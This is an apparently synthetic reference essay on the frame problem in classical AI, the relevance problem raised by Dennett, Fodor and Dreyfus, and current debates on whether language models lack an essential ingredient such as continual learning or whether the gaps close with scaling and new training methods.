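# Hidden obstacles for language-model AI and the comparison with the frame problem

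## The frame problem and what early AI researchers misjudged

The frame problem is how to represent what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unchanged fact. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who worked in the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that uses formal logic, described it in 1969. They wanted a machine to plan by proving what its actions would bring about. In one of their examples, a man with a telephone looks up a number in the phone book, but nothing in their axioms implied that he still had the telephone afterwards. Philosophers later used the name more broadly for the problem of telling what is relevant without checking everything.

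The episode has become a common example of an obstacle that a confident field overlooked. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have improved quickly, and some researchers suspect that this progress hides a similar difficulty. Whether they are right depends partly on what the original difficulty was and what people got wrong about it.

### Painting and moving an object

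The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains the technical version with an object that someone paints and then moves. A designer writes two effect axioms, statements of what each action brings about:

- After Paint(x, c), object x has colour c.
- After Move(x, p), object x is at position p.

Object A starts out red and in the house. Someone paints it blue, then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden, but the axioms imply only that it is now in the garden. They also imply that A was blue right after it was painted, but no axiom links its colour after the move to its colour before the move, so they allow the possibility that moving A changed its colour.

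The obvious repair is to add frame axioms, which state what an action does not do:

- If x has colour c, it still has that colour after any Move(x, p).
- If x is at position p, it is still there after any Paint(x, c).

Now the proof goes through. Painting makes A blue, the frame axiom for colour carries the blue across the move, and the effect axiom for moving puts A in the garden. (The frame axiom for position does no work in this proof, but without it nobody could derive where A stood between the painting and the move.)

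The number of frame axioms becomes a problem in larger worlds. With M actions and N properties there are MN pairs, and every pair in which the action leaves the property unchanged needs its own frame axiom. Most actions leave most properties unchanged, so the total is almost MN. If there are 100 actions and each changes 3 out of 1,000 properties, the designer has to write 300 effect axioms and 99,700 frame axioms. Many of those frame axioms will also sometimes be false. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* (Gryz, 2013) gives an example with toy blocks. Lifting block B off block A normally leaves the top of block C clear, but not if lifting B makes block D fall onto C.

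Ordinary logic has no good way to replace the whole list with a single rule that nothing changes except what the axioms mention. The rule has an open-ended set of exceptions, and ordinary logic is monotonic, meaning that a new premise can add conclusions but can never remove one. For example, moving an object into a pot of paint changes its colour, but a designer who thinks of this later cannot remove the old conclusion that the colour stays the same just by adding the new fact. In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Dennett quotes Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, on the same point. Minsky observed that if axioms are added about which conclusions are irrelevant, the system still derives all the irrelevant conclusions, plus a set of annoying statements about their irrelevance.

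Logicians therefore developed non-monotonic logics, in which a conclusion can hold by default and be withdrawn when new information arrives. McCarthy's version had an axiom to the effect that normal facts persist through normal events. That axiom achieves little on its own, because a machine would still have to prove that each fact was normal. So McCarthy added a rule, circumscription, under which the machine assumes as few abnormalities as the axioms allow.

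Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested the idea on a short story now known as the Yale shooting problem. A man is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at him. The axioms state that loading makes the gun loaded, that a shot from a loaded gun kills (and is abnormal with respect to staying alive), and that normal facts persist. The intended outcome has one abnormality, which is that the man stops being alive when the shot hits him. But the axioms also fit an outcome in which the gun somehow comes unloaded during the wait and the shot does no harm. That outcome has one abnormality too. Neither set of abnormalities contains the other, so minimising them rules out neither outcome. A machine may conclude only what the two outcomes have in common, so it cannot conclude that the man dies. Hanks and McDermott found the same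 failure in every non-monotonic logic they examined, including McDermott's own.

People easily choose between the two outcomes, and much of the later work tried to explain why. *Frame Problem* (Lormand, 1998) describes two proposals. One is to favour the assumption about the earlier time, so that the gun stays loaded through the wait. The other is to note that the story gives a reason to doubt that the man survives but no reason to doubt that the gun stays loaded.

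The solution that went furthest in practice predates the Yale example. In 1980 the logician Raymond Reiter proposed a "frame default", a rule for concluding that a property still holds after an action if it held before and nothing else one can derive contradicts this. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, recounts how researchers left the rule untested for years and then came to doubt it after the Yale result, even though Hanks and McDermott had not used it in their version of default logic. In 1987 researchers noticed that Prolog, an existing programming language, already carried out a restricted form of Reiter's reasoning. Faster software followed, and by 2001 a program based on the rule was checking whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre after several parts of its control system had failed.

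The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the technical frame problem more or less solved. Gryz doubts this and asks why there are still no thinking machines if this problem was what prevented them. He seems to be conflating two problems. The absence of thinking machines is evidence that there was another obstacle, and philosophers had been describing a possible one since the late 1970s.

### The wider problem: what is relevant

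Reiter's rule is a compact way to state that the rest of the world stays the same, but it does not help a machine that knows many facts find the few relevant to its next action.

Dennett illustrates this with three imaginary robots. The first, R1, has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, so when R1 pulls the wagon out, the bomb comes too. R1 has the fact that the bomb is on the wagon in its memory but never connects it with the plan. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side-effects of its plans before acting. The bomb goes off just after R1D1 has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The third robot, R2D1, sorts implications by relevance and ignores the irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, adding thousands of implications to its list of things to ignore, when the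 bomb goes off.

R2D1 has no way of ignoring things without looking at them first, and more knowledge would not give it one. Dennett imagines that R1D1 has the correct probability for every effect of every action. The robot still has to find, in time, the entry that matters among those about wheel noise and the absence of elephants. That entry gives a probability of 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon when the wagon moves.

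Which facts are relevant depends on context. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard. If it is making tea, the relevant fact is that the cup is now ready to fill, whereas if it is cleaning the cupboard, it is the patch of shelf the cup was covering. A designer could specify which facts count in each context, but the robot would still have to recognise which context it is in, and it can do that only by picking out the relevant features of the scene. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI from the 1960s onwards, raised this objection against Minsky's proposal to store knowledge as "frames", descriptions of typical situations (unrelated to frame axioms). He argued that a program would need a second frame to recognise when the first applied, a third to recognise when the second applied, and so on. He took this regress as a sign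 that the whole approach was wrong.

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who did believe that thinking is computation, argued that anything a person knows could turn out to matter when they work out the consequences of an action, just as any observation could turn out to bear on a scientific theory. They therefore cannot safely decide in advance what to ignore. This leaves the problem of when to stop thinking, which Fodor called Hamlet's problem. Fast lookup does not remove it. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but somebody first has to see that those are the things to look up.

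Some AI researchers disputed that this was the frame problem, or that it was a serious problem. Gryz reports Hayes's remark that Fodor "doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". McDermott pointed out that people often overlook consequences, for example when learning chess, so a machine only needs to be about as good at noticing them as people are. Fodor replied that appealing to human limits doesn't answer the question, because nobody has explained how people decide which consequences to consider. He seems right that this is unexplained, but the point matters less to an engineer, because a machine that reliably picked out the right facts would be useful even if no one could state the principle it used.

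The three philosophers also disagree about what would count as a way out. Dennett considers the problem a real discovery about intelligence, as much a puzzle about people as about machines. Fodor considers it a barrier to any computational account of how people form beliefs. Dreyfus sees it as a by-product of trying to build intelligence out of explicit facts and rules, one that would disappear if researchers abandoned that method. Wheeler, whose view is close to Dreyfus's, defines the problem in *Cognition in Context* (2008) in a way all three could probably accept, as the difficulty of explaining how a system without magic acts in ways sensitive to context-dependent relevance. This definition doesn't mention logic, so it can apply to a language model as well as to R1.

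### Common sense and perception

Two other difficulties surprised the field in the same decades. One was common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects, people and causes that adults use without stating it. Gryz cites a pair of sentences from Terry Winograd, who wrote an early language program. In one, the police refuse the students a permit to demonstrate because they fear violence; in the other, because they advocate revolution. The grammar is the same, but "they" means the police in the first and the students in the second, and a reader can tell only by knowing something about police and students. In 1984 a project called CYC set out to supply such knowledge by hand. It planned around 100 million assertions such as "water flows downhill", but after six years, with as many as thirty people typing at once, it had just over a million. Even a complete set would have needed a way to find the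 right assertion at the right moment, which is the problem Dennett's robots faced.

The other was perception. In July 1966, *The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966) assigned a group of summer workers at MIT to build a significant part of a visual system, one that would divide a camera picture into likely objects and background and eventually name the objects. Under its now notorious schedule, the group would work in July on balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, on a plain background, and in August on cigarette packs with writing on them, then tools and cups. The goal was more modest than is often claimed, because it covered only part of vision, but the schedule still allowed only weeks to get from a plain brick to a cup. According to the New York Review of Books, physiologists of the period thought the brain matched features of a scene against stored images, so AI researchers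 decided that it should be easy to make a machine do the same. People see without effort and cannot watch themselves doing it, so they have a poor idea of how much work it takes, which is part of what was later called Moravec's paradox.

### What was foreseen and what was not

At least one person saw these problems early. McCarthy made common sense an explicit goal in his talk "Programs with Common Sense", which he and Minsky date to a November 1958 symposium in Teddington, England, and which was published in 1959. The talk proposed a program that would take in facts as sentences and deduce what to do, such as how to get from a desk to an airport. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was in the audience and disliked it. His objection described the wider frame problem more than ten years before the term existed. In *Discussion of the Paper*, he said the decisive question was how a machine with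 countless millions of facts in memory would choose which ones to use as premises. He doubted that any program could separate the facts in the universe that are relevant to a given problem from all the rest.

In his answer, McCarthy agreed that the model would have to become more complex before it could deal with practical problems. But he held that the small example already contained the conceptual difficulties, and that once researchers had solved them there, they could "easily" increase the complexity. The two men agreed on what the problem was but not on how it would grow. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Dreyfus later identified the same assumption, that going from simple to complex is just going from less to more, as basic to AI.

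*A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) centres its argument about machine translation on common sense. In its example, little John is looking for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." To translate "pen" correctly, one has to know that toy boxes fit into playpens but not into writing pens. Colleagues asked why a machine could not have that knowledge too. Bar-Hillel answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical", because people can infer an unlimited number of facts that they have never stored. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on.

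In the same paper, Bar-Hillel warned against overrating partial success. Suppose a program cuts the possible renderings of a twenty-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about eighty. He argued that the last fifth of the job would still take many times the effort of the first four fifths, and that a few per cent might never be done. He borrowed the phrase "80% fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that most of the work is over.

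Bar-Hillel judged the difficulty of these problems far better than the optimists did. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. Bar-Hillel was less accurate about whether the difficulty was permanent. He wrote that no "existing or imaginable" program could settle the meaning of "pen" in that story, and current language models settle it routinely. People had identified the problems of common sense and relevance early, and their main mistake was to underestimate how hard they were. The narrow frame problem is a partial exception, because the long list of things an action leaves unchanged seems to have surprised researchers. Neither man in the 1958 exchange mentioned these non-effects.

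### Four tests for an obstacle of this kind

This history suggests four tests for whether a present-day difficulty resembles the frame problem. They are this reference's own working criteria.

1. Optimists' plans underrate it. They may well mention it, as McCarthy did, and then budget far too little for it.
2. The demonstrations of the day hide it. Early programs worked in "microworlds" with a few objects and a few possible actions. An early version of SHAKEY, a robot at the research institute SRI, moved about in surroundings so bare that, as Dennett notes, it could afford to go through all its frame axioms.
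3. It gets worse as the domain widens. The number of frame axioms grows with the product of actions and properties, and a robot that may have to make tea or clean the cupboard has more to sort through than one that only ever makes tea.
4. Only a change of method removes it. Writing more frame axioms did not help, and neither did typing in a million facts.

That people underrated a difficulty is weak evidence by itself, because they underrate ordinary engineering work all the time. It is more telling if the difficulty grows as the domain widens. McCarthy and Bar-Hillel disagreed about this growth, and one can measure it before anyone knows the solution. Whether a difficulty needs a new method is usually clear only afterwards, and even then people can argue about what counts as new. Lormand describes a later solution by Reiter that stays within classical logic and mostly avoids the huge list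 of frame axioms, but it requires bold assumptions, such as that the designer knows every possible cause of a given kind of change. A problem can also look hardest when part of a solution already exists. In 1987 the technical problem looked about as bad as it ever would, but Reiter's earlier default rule, which was behind the later program for checking the Shuttle, was already seven years old.

### How a language model is trained and used

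A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula that turns one list of numbers into another. It contains no axioms that anybody wrote. Its behavior depends on its weights (also called parameters), which are numbers set during training that normally stay fixed while the model is in use. A large model has many billions of them.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one, and the training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that really came next more probable. This lowers the average penalty, where the penalty for each token is −log p(next token | preceding tokens). The penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave the right token a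 probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. The procedure repeats this over trillions of tokens. A model that has to continue a story in which someone paints a chair and carries it outside will predict better if its weights reflect that chairs keep their colour when they move. Nobody enters that fact by hand in pretraining, whereas CYC's staff would have typed it in.

Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it responds to requests instead of just continuing text. They also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is trial-and-error training on tasks whose results can be checked automatically. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem or a piece of code, and a program checks the final answer or runs the code against tests. Training then adjusts the weights to make the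 model more likely to do what it did in the successful attempts. This method requires an automatic checker, which doesn't exist for a great deal of human work.

Scaling means improving models by using more computation, data and parameters with broadly the same method. Much of the present disagreement is about how far scaling will improve models, so it concerns the fourth test.

A language model draws on what training left in its weights and on its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. The window holds the conversation so far and any documents the user has supplied. A model can improve at a task by using material in the window, for instance by picking up the rules of an invented game from a few examples. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the weights. The model therefore starts the next conversation without what it learned in this one, unless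 other software saves notes and puts them into the new window.

An agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. It issues a command, the result comes back into the context window as text, and the model uses that result to choose the next command. An agent that changes one file in a large program faces a problem similar to that of the robot with the teacup, because it has to work out which other files the change affects and which it can leave alone, without reading all of them.

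## The view that language models lack an essential ingredient

Some researchers believe that language models lack an essential ingredient, a capacity that current methods would not produce at any scale. They point to the models' inability to keep anything from one job to the next except what fits into notes, or to a similar limit.

This was a common view in early 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for a report on the future of AI research. About 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. This result is hard to interpret because respondents may have differed about what counts as a current approach. Someone who expected companies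 to succeed by adding a better memory system could have answered either way. The survey also predates the models of 2026. It didn't settle which ingredient was missing, and the best-known critics give several different answers.

### Patel: experience that doesn't fit into notes

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, formed his view partly by spending over a hundred hours building small tools that use language models to help produce the show. Patel (2025) concluded that big companies make limited use of the models because it is hard to get ordinary human-like work out of them, not because management is stuffy. He thinks the missing ingredient is continual learning, which means improving through experience while in use, without losing earlier knowledge.

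The main argument in Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* is a dilemma about how AI companies spend their money. They pay suppliers to build practice environments in which models rehearse particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel argues that this rehearsal is pointless if models will soon learn such skills on the job, and that if they won't, AGI is not close, since people don't need to rehearse every program they might use.

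Patel illustrates the point with a dinner conversation. A biologist said that her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thinks this overlooks what makes the biologist valuable, which is that she can learn a task from a few remarks or from her own mistakes. Her lab prepares slides in its own way, and her next small task will be different, so it would be impractical to build a training pipeline for each one.

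Patel answers several objections. Some argue that building a skill in once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. He accepts this for common tools like browsers, but argues that most jobs depend on skills specific to one company. Others expect that building in skills will produce an automated AI researcher, which will then solve the learning problem. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve something that people have worked on for most of a century. He adds that a company with this plan would have no reason to teach its models to make PowerPoint slides. Still others blame slow adoption on the usual delays with new technology. Patel replies that a model with human abilities would be easier to bring in than a new employee, because it could read all of a firm's messages in minutes.

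The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a company that expects a human-like learner in three years still has products to sell this year. Its spending on PowerPoint skills is therefore weak evidence of what it expects. The macrophage example is better evidence because it doesn't depend on anybody's motives.

Patel still held this view in August 2026. By then agents commonly wrote notes to themselves between sessions, but in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026) Patel argued that notes are not enough. He imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each tries it once and writes advice for the next. He argues that no amount of advice would let a student play well on the first try, because the experience has to go into the student's own brain. The example favours his argument because playing the saxophone is a physical skill. Much of what a new employee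 learns, such as which client hates phone calls, can be written down. It is unclear how much of a typical job is more like playing the saxophone.

In December 2025 he expected some company to release a feature in 2026 that it would call continual learning, and he thought the feature would be real progress. But he thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. He also predicted that by 2030 models would earn hundreds of billions of dollars without having automated all knowledge work. He would be wrong if agents with fixed weights and good notes came to do whole jobs as well as experienced people.

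### Sutskever: poor generalisation

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agrees with Patel that continual learning is important but considers another weakness more basic. In Patel's November 2025 interview with him, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever said that models generalise dramatically worse than people, meaning that what they learn carries over less well to new situations.

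Sutskever was puzzled that models did very well on hard tests yet made strange mistakes in ordinary work. For example, a user points out a bug, and the model fixes it but introduces a second one. When told about the second bug, the model brings back the first. He suspects that companies design their training environments with the published tests in mind, and that models generalise too poorly for the resulting skill to extend much beyond those tests. He compares a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does well, and most people would bet on the second student to have the better career.

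Sutskever accepts that a head start from evolution explains why people learn to see and move so quickly. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He infers that people have a better general way of learning. This is plausible but not conclusive, since evolution could have supplied general aids to thought, such as a knack for analogies, that happen to help with mathematics.

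In the interview, Sutskever also discusses a candidate for the missing ingredient, a value function. It estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a grade, and it learns nothing until then. A value function would give it feedback sooner, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows immediately that something went wrong. Sutskever thinks emotions play this role in people. He mentions a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to decide which socks to wear. He doesn't think a value function is the answer, though, because it would only let models learn the same things faster. He has other ideas but would not describe them, so outsiders cannot assess them.

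Sutskever predicted that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". He thought that training with a hundred times more computation would make a difference but would not transform everything. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. Because he expected some further improvement, and enormous revenue for companies even if their methods stalled, neither is strong evidence against his view. A model trained by a larger version of present methods would be strong evidence against it if the model became good at unfamiliar work after about as little practice as a person needs.

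### Sutton and Javed: a world too big to learn in advance

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks language models are the wrong place to start. In Patel's September 2025 interview, *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, Sutton argued that they learn what a person would say rather than what will happen. An agent that learns from experience predicts the result of an action, sees the result and corrects itself. A language model can answer a question about what the user will say next, but if the user says something else, the model doesn't change. Sutton concludes that it has no goal and no standard for the right thing to say.

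Patel objected that models often notice mid-solution that an approach is failing and try another, and that reinforcement learning had already given them the goal of solving olympiad problems. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because it consists of working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas an agent has to learn about the physical world from the world itself. Patel seems to have the stronger argument, since the complaint about goals applies well to pretraining but not to a model that has since been through reinforcement learning.

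Sutton has a stronger argument, the "big world hypothesis", which he shares with his former student Khurram Javed. It holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so an agent can have only approximate knowledge and must keep updating it. For example, employees become useful by learning about their own clients and colleagues, and nobody could have put all of that into the training data. Simulation doesn't solve the problem, because the world is also vastly more complex than any simulator. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview, the two men consider training on synthetic data "a big mistake".

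This resembles Bar-Hillel's objection to McCarthy, because the difficulty grows with the domain. An AI that works in a thousand offices has a thousand sets of local facts to learn. But a big world doesn't by itself require weights that keep changing, because an agent can also record unanticipated facts in a notebook. To show that a notebook isn't enough, Sutton needs something like Patel's saxophone argument.

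Changing the weights during use can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages what the network already knew. In 2025 Sutton cited this as proof that deep learning generalises badly. Gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights to reduce errors, finds a solution to the problems in training, but he sees nothing in it that favours solutions that also work elsewhere. When models do generalise well, he credits researchers for tinkering with them until they did. By the time of the Sequoia interview, he was calling catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with ideas from his continual backprop algorithm.

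That optimism didn't extend to language models. Sutton told Sequoia that they represent about a quarter of intelligence, apparently an impression rather than a measurement. In his 2025 talk *The Oak Architecture*, he said AI needs world models, planning, high-level knowledge that an agent can learn, and a way of learning how to generalise. In 2026 he and Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such agents. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* describes their first research post, in which they argue that standard training spreads the blame for each error over all the weights, so the network absorbs random noise along with real patterns. Their alternative learns to give credit only to signals that help with prediction, and in their tests it found the real pattern where the standard method failed. Their goal, still a very long way off, is an agent with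 a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power a brain uses.

Sutton expects agents that learn from experience to overtake language models. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argued that methods built on human knowledge are repeatedly outperformed by general methods that make better use of growing computing power, and he expects the same to happen to language models. Patel suggested starting with a language model and letting it learn from experience afterwards. Sutton conceded that this was not a bad idea in principle, but said it had always turned out badly in practice.

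In June 2026 Sutton went further, arguing that generative AI is good at imitation but cannot evaluate its own outputs, and so cannot make real discoveries (The Decoder, *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*). This looks wrong as a general claim, because in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Sutton could answer that software can check a proof, so the model need not evaluate it, but that would limit his claim to fields without such a checker.

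### LeCun and Marcus: what text prediction leaves out

Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner, ran Meta's AI research for years before leaving to found AMI Labs. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina (2026) reports on a talk LeCun gave in Paris in July. LeCun called language models useful and good with sequences of symbols, but said they would not lead to real intelligence. He argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

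Yann LeCun made the same case in Seoul in October, according to *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), on the Chinese technology site IT之家. He said that code and mathematics involve predictable sequences, while most information about the real world is much harder to predict. He pointed out that no company has built a car that can drive itself anywhere, in any conditions, although any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice. He wants to build world models, systems that learn physical regularities and causes and use them to predict an action's effects. He expects the next breakthrough to come from these, not from language models.

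The driving example gives LeCun's view less support than he wants. Sutskever, who also raised it in an interview, noted that at five he could probably already recognise cars well enough to drive, so a teenager's few hours of practice build on excellent vision. Self-driving cars are also mostly not language models. Their limits are evidence that the physical world is hard for AI in general, but little evidence about whether text is a bad starting point. A better test would be whether systems built on language models can learn new physical tasks about as fast as people do, since LeCun is wrong about the missing ingredient if they can.

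Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks the gap is in reasoning. He has argued for decades that neural networks are poor at learning abstract rules and need to be combined with symbolic AI, the older approach based on explicit rules and symbols. In a simple example from his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), a network learns to copy binary numbers, but every number in its training ends in 0. People who see the examples infer that the output is the same as the input. A standard network of the time, given 1111, would typically get the last digit wrong, because its training numbers all had a 0 there. Marcus's view implies that bigger networks will keep failing on cases unlike their training data, and that reliable reasoning will come from adding symbolic parts.

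Marcus's view is hard to test now, because companies have added symbolic parts to their language models. At the World Science Festival, one speaker argued that most recent progress came from the "harness", the ordinary software around a language model, with its loops, conditionals and Python interpreters, and that this harness is symbolic AI. If so, every successful agent is evidence for the hybrid approach. But the model also writes most of the Python it runs, so it does at least some of the structured reasoning itself. Success without any tools, on problems unlike the training data, would be clearer evidence against Marcus's view.

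Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but did not change his mind. He stressed that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the work for months, and he argued that current AI could not have done it alone and that AGI had not arrived. His objection is mainly about independence. A model that did much of the work on such a proof can evidently handle a lot of structured reasoning, even if a person chose the direction.

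### Where the critics disagree

Patel, Sutton, LeCun and Marcus all restated their views during 2026. They agree that something is missing, but their diagnoses partly conflict, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Marcus wants to add symbolic machinery, whereas Sutton thinks general methods of search and learning have beaten approaches of that kind throughout the history of AI. Sutton also rejects the language model as a foundation, while Patel thinks it might well serve as one.

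LeCun and Sutskever also interpret language models' success at programming differently. LeCun expects them to do well at it because code is predictable, so he doesn't see their progress as evidence against his view. Sutskever thinks programming shows their weakness most clearly, because a model can win competitions and still alternate between two bugs, bringing one back when it fixes the other.

Some people who hold this view are optimistic about AI progress. Patel expects AGI within a decade or two, and Sutskever's estimate for when a human-like learner will arrive starts at five years. Both think a new idea is needed and that someone will probably find it fairly soon.

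## The view that the known gaps close with scale and engineering

Some people who build language models agree with the critics about most of the weaknesses but expect ordinary progress to remove them, without a conceptual breakthrough. One is Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes Claude. He has said that every few months the public decides either that AI is hitting a wall or that some discovery will change everything, while the models' abilities keep rising smoothly.

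People who expect the gaps to close often run three claims together:

- Scaling alone is enough. More computation, data and parameters will close the gaps with today's methods.
- Scaling plus new training methods is enough. Developers will have to keep changing how they train models, but only in the way they did when they added reinforcement learning.
- Something may be missing, but researchers will find it quickly because AI now speeds up AI research.

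A smooth rise in abilities is consistent with all three, so it can't show which is right. Anyone who expects faster research to close the gaps concedes a good deal to the critics, and disagrees with Patel and Sutskever mostly about how soon someone will find the missing idea.

### Scaling alone

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI comes closest to claiming that scaling alone is enough. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, he considers continual learning a distraction for researchers and expects bigger systems to provide "something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". One precedent is in-context learning, a real but temporary kind of learning that appeared in 2020 in GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text.

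Later evidence is less favourable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses pretraining loss, the average penalty for poor predictions that pretraining reduces. (Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer.) Loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, so comparing it with test results gives a rough idea of what each stage contributed. For test results, Anthropic uses AECI, its version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. A Japanese summary of the article, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists these figures for four OpenAI models:

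| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was clearly the best at predicting text, and scored 10 points above GPT-4o. But o1 and o3, which were hardly better than GPT-4o at predicting text, scored 15.5 and 22 points above it, presumably because of reinforcement learning. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly equal loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Better pretraining helped, but over this period it seems to have helped less than the training that came after it.

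Somebody had to make reinforcement learning work on language models before it could be scaled, and more computation would not have done that. A defender of scaling alone could fairly answer that, since it started working, reinforcement learning has been one more thing to scale.

### What "scale" means if algorithms did most of the work

In the same article, Kaplan says algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

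This weakens arguments on both sides. If scaling means using more resources with broadly the same method, it did not produce most of the recent progress, and a graph of that progress is poor evidence about what scaling alone would achieve. But the critics' predictions about scaling also matter less. Sutskever may be right that a hundred times more computation would not transform what current methods can do, but methods are soon replaced.

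Algorithms and scale are also hard to separate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability, and the size of that fall can depend on how much compute a developer has. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments that compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. Switching to the transformer was equivalent to a sixfold increase in compute at about 10^15 operations, a 28-fold increase at 10^17, and an estimated 91-fold increase at the scale of the original 2017 transformer.

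According to *Dario Amodei — We Are Near the End of the Exponential*, a summary of his February 2026 conversation with Patel, Amodei still holds that raw compute, data and a training objective that works at scale matter more than clever methods. This may be compatible with Kaplan's view, because much of the cleverness may have gone into finding methods that make good use of more compute.

The record therefore best fits the claim that the gaps close with scaling plus new training methods. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024. That was roughly when leading labs turned to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Critics can call this a new method and say that something had been missing, while optimists can call it engineering. The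 label matters less for predicting when a gap will close than the fact that the labs found the change and used it. An obstacle that requires a new method is also less alarming in a field that changes its methods often.

The step from this change to the next one is doubtful. Amodei argues that gains from reinforcement learning grow predictably with compute on many kinds of task, not just mathematics contests, but a new employee's first month isn't a set of graded tasks. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer in early 2026 that a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data from arbitrary experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve, and nobody had demonstrated this.

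### Amodei on continual learning, and the case for a substitute

In August 2025, two months after Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", Amodei said that Anthropic had "some evidence" that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. By February 2026, Amodei was also arguing that the gap might not matter much. He told Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the technology had improved about as fast as he had expected. According to the summary, he thinks broad pretraining and context windows of a million tokens already cover most of what people mean by learning on the job. He sees advantages in agents that learn as they work, but has warned that they would bring new safety problems.

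Amodei has claimed both that continual learning is easier than it looks and that AI can largely do without it. Outsiders can't judge the first claim without seeing Anthropic's evidence, but they can examine the reasoning behind the second.

In rough outline, an agent keeps everything it sees during a job in its context window. Before it stops, it writes short memories, for example that a client prefers German, and these go into the window at the start of every later job. It also writes longer documentation, which it stores on disk and looks up when needed.

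Suppose, for illustration, that the window holds a million tokens and each job needs half of them. If the agent does ten jobs a day and adds 1,000 tokens of memories after each one, the other half fills up in 50 days. At 100 tokens per job, filling it takes 500 days. Meanwhile, the developer releases a better model every few months, and the new model takes over the notes and shortens them. The agent picks up facts through its notes and gets more capable through retraining.

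Developers could use existing methods to train models to keep better notes. After a model finished a job, they could give its notes to a fresh copy, assign that copy a mix of similar and unrelated jobs, and reward good results while penalizing long notes. The unrelated jobs would teach the model when to ignore the notes.

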